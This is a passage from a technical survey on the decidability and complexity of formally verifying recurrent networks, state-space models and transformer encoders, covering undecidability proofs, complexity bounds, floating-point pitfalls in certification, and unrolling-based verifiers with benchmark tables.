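- Line 1: if the first counter is positive, subtract 1 and stay on line 1. If it is zero, go to line 2, the final line.

Its run consists of three steps: add and go to 1, subtract and go to 1, find zero and go to 2. The state-space model reads this run as a sequence of three symbols, each containing an action and the line to go to next. The model has three layers and should accept only sequences that describe a correct run ending on the final line.

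The first layer keeps the counters. It adds 1 to its state for each addition, subtracts 1 for each subtraction, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. For the run above, the first counter is 1, then 0, then 0. A forged run that skips the subtraction would record the counter as zero while the count is still 1.

The second layer has to compare each step with the program, so it needs to know the previous line as well as the current one. For each line of the program, it keeps a number r and updates it by

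rₜ = rₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ

where xₜ is 1 if the machine is now on that line and 0 if not. Older entries shrink so quickly that they cannot cause confusion. If xₜ is 0, then r is at most 1/12 when the previous entry was 0, and between 1/4 and 1/3 when it was 1. If xₜ is 1, both ranges move up by 1. The four ranges do not overlap, so a small ReLU network can recover the previous entry from r. Another ReLU network then outputs 0 if the step follows the program and agrees with the counters, and a positive number if it does not.

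The third layer adds up these errors. The model accepts if the sum is zero at the end of the input and the last line in the input is the machine's final line. It therefore accepts some input exactly when the Minsky machine reaches its final line, which makes satisfiability undecidable for state-space models.

Each state update in this proof multiplies every entry of the old state by 1, 1/4 or 0, then adds the input. The multipliers never depend on the input, so the result covers both fixed-matrix and diagonal designs.

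### Transformers without any recurrence

Verification can be undecidable even without recurrence. Transformer encoders are not recurrent, because they process the whole text in a fixed number of layers, but Sälzer and colleagues prove that verification is undecidable for a common theoretical version of them.

Their unsolvable problem is a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle specifies a finite set of tile types, which tiles may sit side by side, which tile may follow which in the next row, and the first and last tiles. The task is to fill a triangle, as large as necessary, with rows of one, two, three and more tiles. No algorithm can tell for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

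The encoder's input is a triangle of tiles written out row by row. For example, the text aabdcd describes the rows a, ab and dcd. The first two of the encoder's four layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the text. In the third, each tile attends to its left and right neighbours and to the tile in the same column of the next row. If rows are counted from 0, a tile in row r finds that tile r + 1 places later in the text, so the b in row 1 attends to the c two places later. ReLU networks check the rules, and the fourth layer collects all violations at the last position, so the encoder accepts exactly the correct solutions.

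This proof relies on two features that practical transformers usually lack: position numbers that keep growing with the text, and hardmax, which divides all the attention equally among the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result also holds for softmax. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about deployed transformers than the state-space theorem is about deployed state-space models. But it does show that even a model with no recurrence can be impossible to verify in general, because the encoder can use the text itself as its memory instead of a state.

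### Unlimited length and growing precision

| Model | Unsolvable problem | What the input describes | Binary digits for an input of length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU recurrent network (Bollig) | Post's correspondence problem | A sequence of string pairs | Proportional to n |
| State-space model (Alsmann and Lange) | Two-counter machine | A run of the machine | Proportional to log n |
| Transformer encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | Triangular tiling | Rows of tiles | Proportional to log n |

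In all three proofs the input can be arbitrarily long, and longer inputs require numbers with more digits. Bollig's automaton stores every bit it has read, so it needs a million binary digits after reading a million bits, while a counter that has gone up a million times needs only 20. The trick with division by 4 still works when numbers are rounded, and Alsmann and Lange calculate that six bits are enough for it. Their theorem therefore still holds for models whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and so does the theorem for transformer encoders.

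Removing either ingredient makes the question decidable, although answering it can still take an enormous amount of computation. In one of Bollig's exercises, each unit in the recurrent layer outputs only 0 or 1, so n units have only 2ⁿ possible states, and satisfiability is decidable for inputs of every length. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the same distinction in terms of computing power. A recurrent network with fixed precision and a constant number of operations per symbol recognises only the patterns that a machine with finitely many configurations can. Without these two limits, recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can.

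The theorems describe idealised models, since no real computer adds digits to its numbers as a text gets longer. This offers limited reassurance, because a signed 32-bit counter behaves exactly like the ideal one until it overflows, after about two billion additions.

### What the theorems rule out

For each of these classes, the theorems rule out a single procedure that is fully automatic, sound and complete for the whole class, but they do not rule out verifying a particular network. For example, we can prove that the value of Bollig's two-node automaton never exceeds 3/4 once the string contains an *a*. Reading *a* always produces the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and reading *b* only swaps them, so the value stays at 1/3 or 2/3. This proof covers strings of every length and applies equally to the ReLU network that copies the automaton.

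Incomplete methods are still possible, and Alsmann and Lange recommend developing them. But a sound verifier for one of these classes must fail to settle infinitely many queries. If it failed on only finitely many, we could make it complete by adding a table of the right answers for those, and no complete verifier can exist for these classes.

A program can still find a counterexample whenever one exists by trying every input in order of length. If none exists, the program never stops. Any fixed, sound system of mathematical proof must also leave some safe networks without a proof of safety. Otherwise, a program could alternate between searching for a counterexample and searching for a proof, and one of the searches would always succeed. That program would be a complete verifier, which cannot exist.

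The theorems don't establish how common such networks are in practice. All these proofs use deliberately constructed weights, and a network trained to filter spam may behave much more simply.

### Does Rice's theorem make alignment undecidable?

Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from results of this type. They argue that no algorithm can verify alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its designers intend. They rely on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

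*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument with a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the function returns "true" for the model's output on every input. If a perfect verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and produces an unacceptable output exactly when the verdict is "aligned", so the verifier would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave.

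The argument from Rice's theorem is valid for arbitrary programs, but it extends only to classes of systems that can run them. ReLU feedforward networks can't, and case splitting can decide non-trivial properties of these networks, such as whether the output always stays below 1.2. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem shows that recurrent networks can run arbitrary programs, but only with unlimited precision and running time. Developers also need to verify only the system they are building, and they can choose a design that makes this easier.

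Melo and colleagues draw the same distinction and propose building systems from components with proven properties, while ensuring that the systems always halt. A single pass through a feedforward network always ends, as does a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps. If the input to such a network has L bits, a verifier can in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. But a language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so deployed systems impose a maximum length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit.

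Being able to decide whether a model halts is not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues say it is. The recurrent network in Bollig's proof performs one update per letter and stops at the end of the string, so it halts on every input, but whether it accepts any input is still undecidable. Properties become decidable again when one fixed limit on the number of steps applies to all inputs. For example, a model that reads one symbol per step and always stops within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols, so only finitely many cases need checking. The concrete designs in Melo and colleagues' paper, such as a global step counter, do have a fixed limit.

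Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable, and that a system that halts isn't necessarily aligned. They suggest aiming for something like 2⁸⁰ possible states instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Checking 2⁸⁰ states individually, at a billion per second, would still take about 38 million years.

Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge function on each output, instead of verifying the network, and substitute a harmless default for any output that fails. This guarantees that every output the system returns passes the judge function, because the system only has to check one output at a time. The method requires extra computation and gives some useless answers, and somebody still has to write a judge function that captures what people want.

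Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness doesn't remove the problem. Exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though the search may be too long to run. But a guarantee for all finite hardware configurations is undecidable, by a theorem that Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Input length is similar, in that verification is decidable up to a fixed length but not for inputs of any length. The reply matters if a guarantee has to cover every machine that a system might later run on, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one machine of known size.

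Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That does not follow, because a theorem about all systems together does not rule out a proof for one of them. One counterexample uses a rewriting rule that compares a program's answers to the inputs 0 and 1. If they are equal, the new program returns that answer plus one on every input, and otherwise it never returns anything. This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem, since it makes some safe programs unsafe and keeps others safe. If the first program returns 1 on every input, the next returns 2, then 3, and so on. The behaviour changes with every rewrite, yet a one-line induction proves that the answer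 is always a positive number.

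## What finite precision and limited length make possible

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits (fixed-width arithmetic), and most applications cap the length of their inputs. Either restriction makes verifying recurrent networks decidable, and the amount of computation needed depends on the architecture.

### A recurrent network as a finite-state machine

In fixed-width arithmetic, a state of fixed size has only finitely many possible values. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose state holds D k-bit numbers is therefore a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ nodes. Each node is a possible value of the state, and each input symbol leads from one node to another.

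Verification then becomes a search through a finite graph. The search starts at the initial state, follows every symbol from each value it reaches, and marks those values. If the network accepts at a marked value, the search has found an accepted input. If the search runs out of new values without reaching such a value, the network accepts no input of any length.

This search works for very small networks. Four numbers of 8 bits each have 2³² joint values, about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can search. But a state of 64 numbers at 16 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ values, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. At a billion values per second, checking them all would take nearly 10²⁹² years, and 64 numbers is a tiny state for a language model. The search only has to visit values that some input produces. There may be far fewer of those, but usually nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

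### How long the shortest accepted input can be

The same argument limits how long an input we need to consider. Suppose a network starts in state 0 and reads the input abcd, which takes it through the states 3, 5, 3 and 7. It is in state 3 after a and again after c, so the symbols b and c made no difference to what followed. The shorter input ad takes the network through 3 and 7 and ends in the same state. We can keep cutting symbols this way until no state occurs twice, so the shortest accepted input has at most as many symbols as the state has possible values.

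A state-space model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number has 2ᴸᵈᵇ possible joint states. Alsmann and Lange prove a looser bound of 2²ᴸᵈᵇ on the input length that needs checking, because they require the layers' inputs as well as their states to match at the two positions. Fixed-width arithmetic therefore has much the same effect as a length limit.

The limit can be extremely high, and some models come close to it. Suppose a filter has a signed 32-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each symbol, and the filter accepts only when the counter is negative. The counter first becomes negative when it overflows at symbol 2,147,483,648, so the shortest accepted input has that many symbols. The filter rejects every shorter input, so someone who tested only those could wrongly conclude that it accepts nothing.

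The search needs little memory, although it may take exponentially long. Alsmann and Lange describe a procedure that guesses the input one symbol at a time and stores only the current state and a step counter. For a single layer with 64 numbers at 16 bits, the state takes 1,024 bits and the counter 2,048, for a total of 384 bytes. By a theorem Savitch published in 1970, a systematic search can replace the guessing if the memory is roughly squared, which here gives on the order of a megabyte. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, but a problem in PSPACE may still take too long to solve in practice.

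### The same limit written in unary and in binary

Complexity classes measure the time or memory needed to answer a question relative to the question's size, so it matters how the limits in the question are written. The number 1,000,000 takes a million marks in unary notation, which uses one mark per unit, but only 20 digits in binary, which is base 2.

One way to check whether a model accepts any input of at most n symbols is to guess such an input and run the model on it once. This takes up to n steps of the model, which is linear in the length of n if n is written in unary, but exponential if n is written in binary. The problem is therefore in NP in the first case and in NEXPTIME in the second.

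*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) relates the binary and unary notations for bit width to practice. A downloaded network may come with a short number specifying how many bits to use, which corresponds to binary notation. If the network is already on the hardware, the hardware's registers physically contain that many bits, so unary is the more realistic measure. Common hardware formats have 8 to 64 bits, so the results for width in binary matter less in practice than in theory.

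The table gives the complexity of the satisfiability problem for state-space models (from Alsmann and Lange) and transformer encoders (from Sälzer and colleagues). Precision is unlimited in the rows about length, and length is unlimited in the rows about width.

| Restriction | State-space model, fixed matrix | State-space model, diagonal | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
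| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Constant bit width | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (6 bits or more) | In NEXPTIME if positions repeat |
| Bit width in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | In NEXPTIME if positions repeat; NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary positions |
| Bit width in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | No separate result |

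The completeness results for encoders with a length limit hold for any class that includes the hardmax encoders from the undecidability proof. "Positions repeat" means the numbers encoding a token's position start again after a fixed number of tokens.

### Where the hardness comes from

The NP-hardness proof for state-space models needs only addition. In a simple version of the problem, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 11. The model reads symbols that stand for these numbers. For each symbol, it adds the number to a running total and adds 1 to that symbol's count. It accepts if the total is 11 and no count exceeds 1, so it accepts the symbol for 5 followed by the symbol for 6. This problem is easy with three numbers, but nobody knows a fast method for long lists of large numbers. Alsmann and Lange use the general version, in which columns of a matrix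 have to add up to a given vector.

The stronger PSPACE result uses temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences such as "p holds until q holds". Deciding whether any sequence satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete. A state-space model can only look back, so it reads the sequence in reverse and keeps a number r for each "until" statement:

rₜ = min(1, pₜ · rₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

Here pₜ is 1 if p holds at the current position and 0 otherwise, and likewise for qₜ. The value becomes 1 when q holds, stays 1 as long as p holds, and drops to 0 when neither does. In the model, the linear update computes the sum and the layer's feedforward network caps it at 1. The construction needs only six bits per number, however long the formula is.

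This update multiplies the old state by pₜ, which depends on the current symbol. Diagonal models allow that but fixed-matrix models don't, so the proof doesn't cover fixed-matrix models. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether those are easier to verify.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification stays NP-complete for feedforward networks whose weights are already in fixed-width arithmetic, so rounding alone does not explain the jump from NP to PSPACE. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had argued that such networks are harder to verify than networks with real arithmetic, based on a PSPACE-hardness proof. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the form of the query, in which the conditions can address individual bits and the width is a separate binary number that does not count towards the size of the network.

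Recurrent models with constant width are harder to verify than feedforward networks because even their shortest counterexample can be exponentially long, as with the 32-bit counter. A counterexample for a feedforward network has a fixed size.

### Transformers that count further than recurrent networks

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that even a small transformer can enforce conditions on extremely long texts, because it can attend to the whole text so far. They study unique-hard attention, a simplification in which each position copies information from only the highest-scoring position. A fixed rule breaks ties by picking the leftmost or the rightmost position. A mask restricts attention to earlier positions.

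Their construction reads texts made of numbered blocks, such as

0000a#0001b#0010c# … #1111b#

At each # sign, the model attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by 1. With N binary digits, a model whose size is polynomial in N can enforce a row of 2ᴺ blocks. A second row follows, numbered from 0000 again. Each block in this row attends to the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the one directly above it. The model can therefore check rules between neighbouring rows as well as within a row.

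Such rows can record a computation, with one row for the contents of memory at each step. The proof uses a machine that counts in binary from a row of 2ⁿ zeros to a row of 2ⁿ ones, which takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. For n = 10, each row has 1,024 digits and the count takes at least 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The transformer accepts only a complete record of this run, so its shortest accepted input has at least that many rows.

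A recurrent network that accepts the same texts needs at least as many possible states as the shortest text has symbols. For n = 10, its state must therefore have at least 1,024 bits, equal to 64 numbers of 16 bits each. For n = 30, it must have more than a billion bits, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that some conditions need a recurrent network exponentially larger than a transformer. Compared with an explicitly written finite automaton, the gap is doubly exponential.

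This compactness makes verification harder. Checking whether one of these transformers accepts no input at all, known as the emptiness problem, is EXPSPACE-complete. The upper bound comes from translating the transformer into a temporal-logic formula that is at most exponentially longer, then testing that formula with memory polynomial in its length. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for any EXPSPACE-complete problem, whereas it is still unknown whether one exists for NP-complete problems.

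### Masks, ties and positions

This result is compatible with the upper bound of Sälzer and colleagues, who place satisfiability for fixed-width encoders in NEXPTIME, because the two results are about different transformers. The encoders behind the NEXPTIME bound have no mask, so every position can attend to the whole text, and their position codes repeat every p tokens. Two tokens with the same symbol and position code begin with identical vectors, and since both attend to the same text, their vectors remain identical in every layer.

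Apart from rounding effects, the encoder's output does not change when two blocks of p tokens that start at the same point in the cycle are swapped, as long as the last token stays in place. Because the output does not depend on which block came later, the encoder cannot identify "the most recent block with this number". Sälzer and colleagues use this limitation to shorten long inputs. They remove blocks whose absence changes neither the attention weights nor the weighted sums, until the remaining input is at most exponentially long. Guessing such an input and running the encoder on it takes exponential time, which gives the NEXPTIME bound.

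The construction of Bergsträßer and colleagues needs no position codes, because the mask separates earlier from later tokens. But it also depends on the rule for ties. If ties go to the leftmost position, a search for an earlier block with the same number always returns the one in the first row, so the construction can no longer compare the third row with the second. For this variant, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a NEXPTIME upper bound.

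Real language models use softmax attention instead of unique-hard attention. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with softmax, the shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long if the model rounds to a fixed number of bits both inside and outside attention. This bound is essentially the best possible, because a one-layer model with p bits can accept exactly the texts with at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. If the precision inside attention instead grows with the logarithm of the text's length, satisfiability is undecidable even for two-layer models. The proof translates equations between whole numbers into such models, and no algorithm can decide in general whether these equations have a solution.

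*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) describes fully rounded softmax transformers with a mask but no position codes as automata. A token's stored vectors stay available for the rest of the text, so the automaton can never return to a state after leaving it. If two such transformers agree on every input up to a certain computable length, they agree on all inputs, so finitely many tests could in principle prove a model equivalent to a trusted reference.

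The required length is the smaller of two bounds. The first contains the number of representable values raised to the power of the attention head's width plus one, which is 2¹⁰⁴⁰ for 16-bit numbers and a width of 64. The second depends on the vocabulary, and with two symbols and a fixed number format it grows with the square of the number of layers. Even then, the number of texts to test doubles with each symbol added to the length.

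### When a fixed state is easier to verify

In the worst case, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state can be easier to verify than a transformer of similar size. A search through a recurrent model doesn't need to store earlier tokens, because the current state contains everything that affects later steps. A transformer can attend to any earlier token, and with unique-hard attention this raises the complexity of verification from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

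Recurrent networks have this advantage partly because they can express less than transformers of the same size. Rewriting one of Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers as a recurrent network would make it exponentially larger and correspondingly harder to verify. For softmax models that round everywhere, the doubly exponential inputs disappear. If the query allows at most n tokens, with n in unary, the table lists both state-space models and transformer encoders as NP-complete. The comparison therefore supports using small recurrent states when a guarantee has to cover inputs of every length, but it gives little indication of which of two trained models an existing tool would verify faster.

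### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The finite-state argument applies to the deployed model only if the search rounds exactly as that model does. This is hard to ensure because the result can depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision if the machine rounds down and works from left to right. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it equals 1. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs, so the same state and symbol can lead to different next states. The number of states is still finite, but a sound search has to follow every possible next state.

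Verifiers that work in real arithmetic ignore these details, so even a very simple proof about a recurrent model can fail when the model runs in floating point. A counter that goes up by 1 at each step eventually passes 20 million in real arithmetic, but in single precision it stops at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer has any effect. A filter that should raise an alarm when the counter reaches 20 million would never do so.

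Rounding can also invalidate certificates for ordinary image classifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened pictures until a complete verifier only just certified them as robust. They then took the allowed variation that came closest to changing the label and added random changes of around 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels. This produced pictures that the deployed network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled them out.

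Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that should be less vulnerable because its implementation is formally verified, it computes with exact fractions, and it is conservative by design. The certifier uses a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top score and any other score can change as the input changes. It certifies a picture against all changes up to size ε if every such gap is larger than L · ε.

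On three normally trained models, Murray found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the standard sizes, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, found none. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the addition and subtraction almost exactly cancel, and L stays the same. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to an activation of 0.3 gives 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting it again leaves 0.3125.

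The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test pictures correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures for changes up to 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within that distance that the network labeled differently. Similar alterations produced 204 false certificates on a clothing dataset and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

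Murray fixes this by calculating how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the allowed distance and requiring a correspondingly larger gap. The new check rejects every certificate that the search refuted and takes milliseconds per picture, but it covers only feedforward networks. In a recurrent network, each step starts from a state that already contains the rounding errors of earlier steps, so the calculation would have to bound their combined effect over the whole run.

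## Unrolling a recurrent network to a fixed number of steps

The most direct way to reason about a whole run of a recurrent network is to unroll it, which means writing the run out as one feedforward network. The unrolled network contains one copy of the original for each step, all with the same weights. Where the original stores a value for the next step, the unrolled network has an ordinary connection from one copy to the next. The two networks are equivalent for that number of steps, so any feedforward verifier that supports their activation functions can check the unrolled one.

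### One unit, five steps and six steps

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, illustrate unrolling with a network that has a single recurrent unit:

vₜ = max(0, vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with v₀ = 0

This accumulator keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. For example, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose that every input lies between −3 and 3, and that the forbidden condition is an output of 16 or more at any of the first five steps. The unrolled network has five inputs and five ReLU units:

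v₁ = ReLU(x₁), v₂ = ReLU(v₁ + x₂), …, v₅ = ReLU(v₄ + x₅)

Interval bounds are enough to verify the property. The first copy of the unit returns at most 3, the second at most 6, and so on up to 15 for the fifth, so the output never reaches 16. The query also covers shorter inputs, because it checks the output after every copy and no output depends on later inputs.

The property is false with a sixth step, since six inputs of 3 produce 18. The certificate covers only five steps, so the verifier has to solve a new, larger query to find this failure.

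### How fast the query grows

Unrolling a network with n stored values to t steps adds (t − 1) · n nodes. The network grows linearly, but complete verifiers take time exponential in the number of ReLU units in the worst case, so each extra step can multiply the verification time by as much as 2ⁿ. A network with 16 recurrent units has 128 units when unrolled to eight steps, giving about 3 × 10³⁸ on/off patterns.

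Jacoby and colleagues point out that real applications can involve hundreds of steps. They trained a small network to recognise speakers and tested it with RNSVerify, the first general verifier based on unrolling. On a query with 180 steps, RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

### Exact encodings for agents

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) present RNSVerify, a tool for verifying agents that act repeatedly in an environment. A recurrent network chooses each action from everything it has observed so far, and the environment then changes according to a piecewise-linear rule. RNSVerify translates a run of a chosen number of steps into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it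 is off. A solver can then prove that a property holds for that number of steps or return a run that violates it.

The way the unrolled network passes inputs along considerably affects the size of this program. A feedforward network receives all its inputs in the first layer, but the fifth copy of a recurrent network doesn't use the fifth input until much later, so the layers in between have to pass it along. Akintunde and colleagues tried two methods. One multiplies every input by its weights at the start and passes on the results. The other passes on the raw inputs and applies the weights only when a copy uses them.

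They compared the two methods on an agent with 16 recurrent units whose task was to balance a pendulum. Each observation has two numbers, the angle and angular velocity, but multiplying by the weights turns these into 16. At eight steps, the first method therefore needed 11,130 variables and the second 4,970. They checked whether the pendulum could be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after one to eight steps. The solver settled all 32 queries with either method, but at eight steps it took 240 to 693 seconds with the first method and less than one second with the other. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it in the same direction three times instead of correcting the fall.

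Even the smaller encoding included a fresh unrolling from the first observation for every action, so an eight-step program contained the first step many times. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio replaced it with a direct encoding that reuses the previous step's state, so the number of variables grows only linearly with the horizon.

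In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) then combined this encoding with bound propagation. Their verifier first propagates bounds through all the steps, which sometimes proves the property immediately. If it doesn't, the bounds often show that some units are always on or always off, so the solver doesn't have to consider both cases for those units.

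The table compares the three methods on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The queries test whether the lander's tilt stays below a given angle after t steps, for three angles. Solving times are shown as ranges in seconds, with a limit of 10,000.

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
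| 2 | 195–211 | 12.5–19.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | Timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | Timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The 2019 encoding is clearly obsolete, but the latest improvement is smaller than Hosseini and colleagues suggest. They describe a speedup of around ten times over the previous best method at longer horizons, whereas their figures for nine and ten steps show a speedup of about two to four times. Going from five steps to ten still multiplies the solving time by 8 to 11, and ten steps cover only a short flight.

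### Bounds that loosen at every step

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods, but in a recurrent network each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the errors can build up.

Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which this happens very visibly. The network reads two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step, and updates its state by

zₜ = ReLU(zₜ₋₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)), with z₀ = 0

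The amount subtracted is always at least as large as the amount added, so the state stays at 0. Interval bounds don't capture this because they treat the two amounts as independent. They allow adding 1 while subtracting 0, so the upper bound on the state rises by 1 at each step. Interval bounds can prove that z stays at or below 2 for two steps, but not for three.

Linear bounds give a tighter relaxation. CROWN's upper line for the first term is (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, and subtracting x₁ + x₂ leaves (1 − 3x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at most 1/2. The bound now rises by 1/2 per step, while the true value stays the same. The proof therefore works for four steps, two more than before, and fails at the fifth.

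*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first to apply linear bounds of this kind to recurrent networks. It starts at the final output and works backwards through every step until it has a linear function of all the inputs. It also covers long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common recurrent design with "gates". These are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added. Gates make verification harder because the update contains products such as sigmoid(a) · tanh(b), where both factors depend on the input. POPQORN bounds each product between two planes, which it finds by gradient descent.

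Ko and colleagues tested networks that read a handwritten digit as a sequence of slices. They report a certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which the bounds still prove that the label stays the same. They also searched for actual attacks. The table gives the averages for networks with 32 units.

| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Change in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 |
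| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 |
| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The smallest change that alters the label lies between the last two columns. For the simple networks, the attack figure is 13 times the certified radius at four steps and 35 times at fourteen. The attacks did not get easier on longer sequences, which suggests that the certified radius shrinks mainly because the bounds get looser. Certification was also slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 digits took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with fourteen.

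*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found tighter planes with less computation. Its verifier, Prover, samples 100 points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane that lies below all of them. The surface could still dip below this plane between the samples, so Prover calculates the exact depth of the largest dip, by finding where the derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. This makes the bound sound.

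The plane that fits best at one unit does not always give the best bound on the final output. So Prover computes five candidate planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the weighted mix that most improves the final margin between the labels. On a seven-step network where only the first slice of the digit could change, Prover took 348 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN, and certified larger changes.

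Prover's success rate fell as the number of steps increased. When every pixel could change by up to 0.01, it certified 91% of correctly classified digits for an LSTM with 32 units and four steps, but only 63% for one with seven steps. Widening the four-step network to 128 units did not lower the rate, which was 95%.

Ryou and colleagues also verified speech classifiers, including the calculations that turn raw sound into the network's input. On recordings of spoken digits, which had 14.7 steps on average, the simpler version of Prover, without mixed planes, certified 86% at a noise level of −90 decibels and 70% at −80. On a harder task with 35 words, the full version certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100.

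These noise levels are extremely low. At −100 decibels, no sample changes by more than a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude. In 16-bit audio, the peak is at most 32,768 times the smallest possible change, so the certificate covers no other 16-bit recording. The certificates at −80 decibels allow each sample to change by at most about three times the smallest possible change.

### Splitting only the units that matter most

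Branch and bound can tighten loose bounds, as it does in feedforward networks. In the example above, splitting on whether x₂ exceeds x₁ at one step gives two cases, and the state cannot rise at that step in either case. A single split therefore lowers the five-step bound from 2.5 to 2, which completes the proof. But at 20 steps the bound is 10, and lowering it to 2 takes splits at 16 different steps. If every split doubles the number of cases, there are 65,536 cases to check.

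Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, try to use a few splits where they help most. Their verifier first computes POPQORN's bounds. If these don't prove robustness, it uses SHAP, which estimates how much each internal value contributes to an output, to rank the units whose weighted sum could be either positive or negative. It then splits the five highest-ranked units, starting with the earliest time step, because a split at an early step tightens the bounds at all later ones. For tanh and sigmoid, a split makes the bounds tighter but not exact. For LSTMs, the verifier searches for the best place to split instead of always splitting at zero.

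To measure the benefit of splitting, Lin and Hong gradually increased the allowed change until the plain bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could still certify the input for a change of that size. They used 50 inputs for each network.

| Network | Data | Steps | Plain bounds failed | Splitting succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 32 units | CIFAR-10 images | 8 | 47 | 33 |
| ReLU, 32 units | CIFAR-10 images | 32 | 50 | 17 |
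| ReLU, 32 units | Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 50 | 24 |
| ReLU, 32 units | Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 50 | 11 |
| LSTM, 8 units | Handwritten digits | 2 | 49 | 38 |
| LSTM, 8 units | Handwritten digits | 7 | 50 | 15 |

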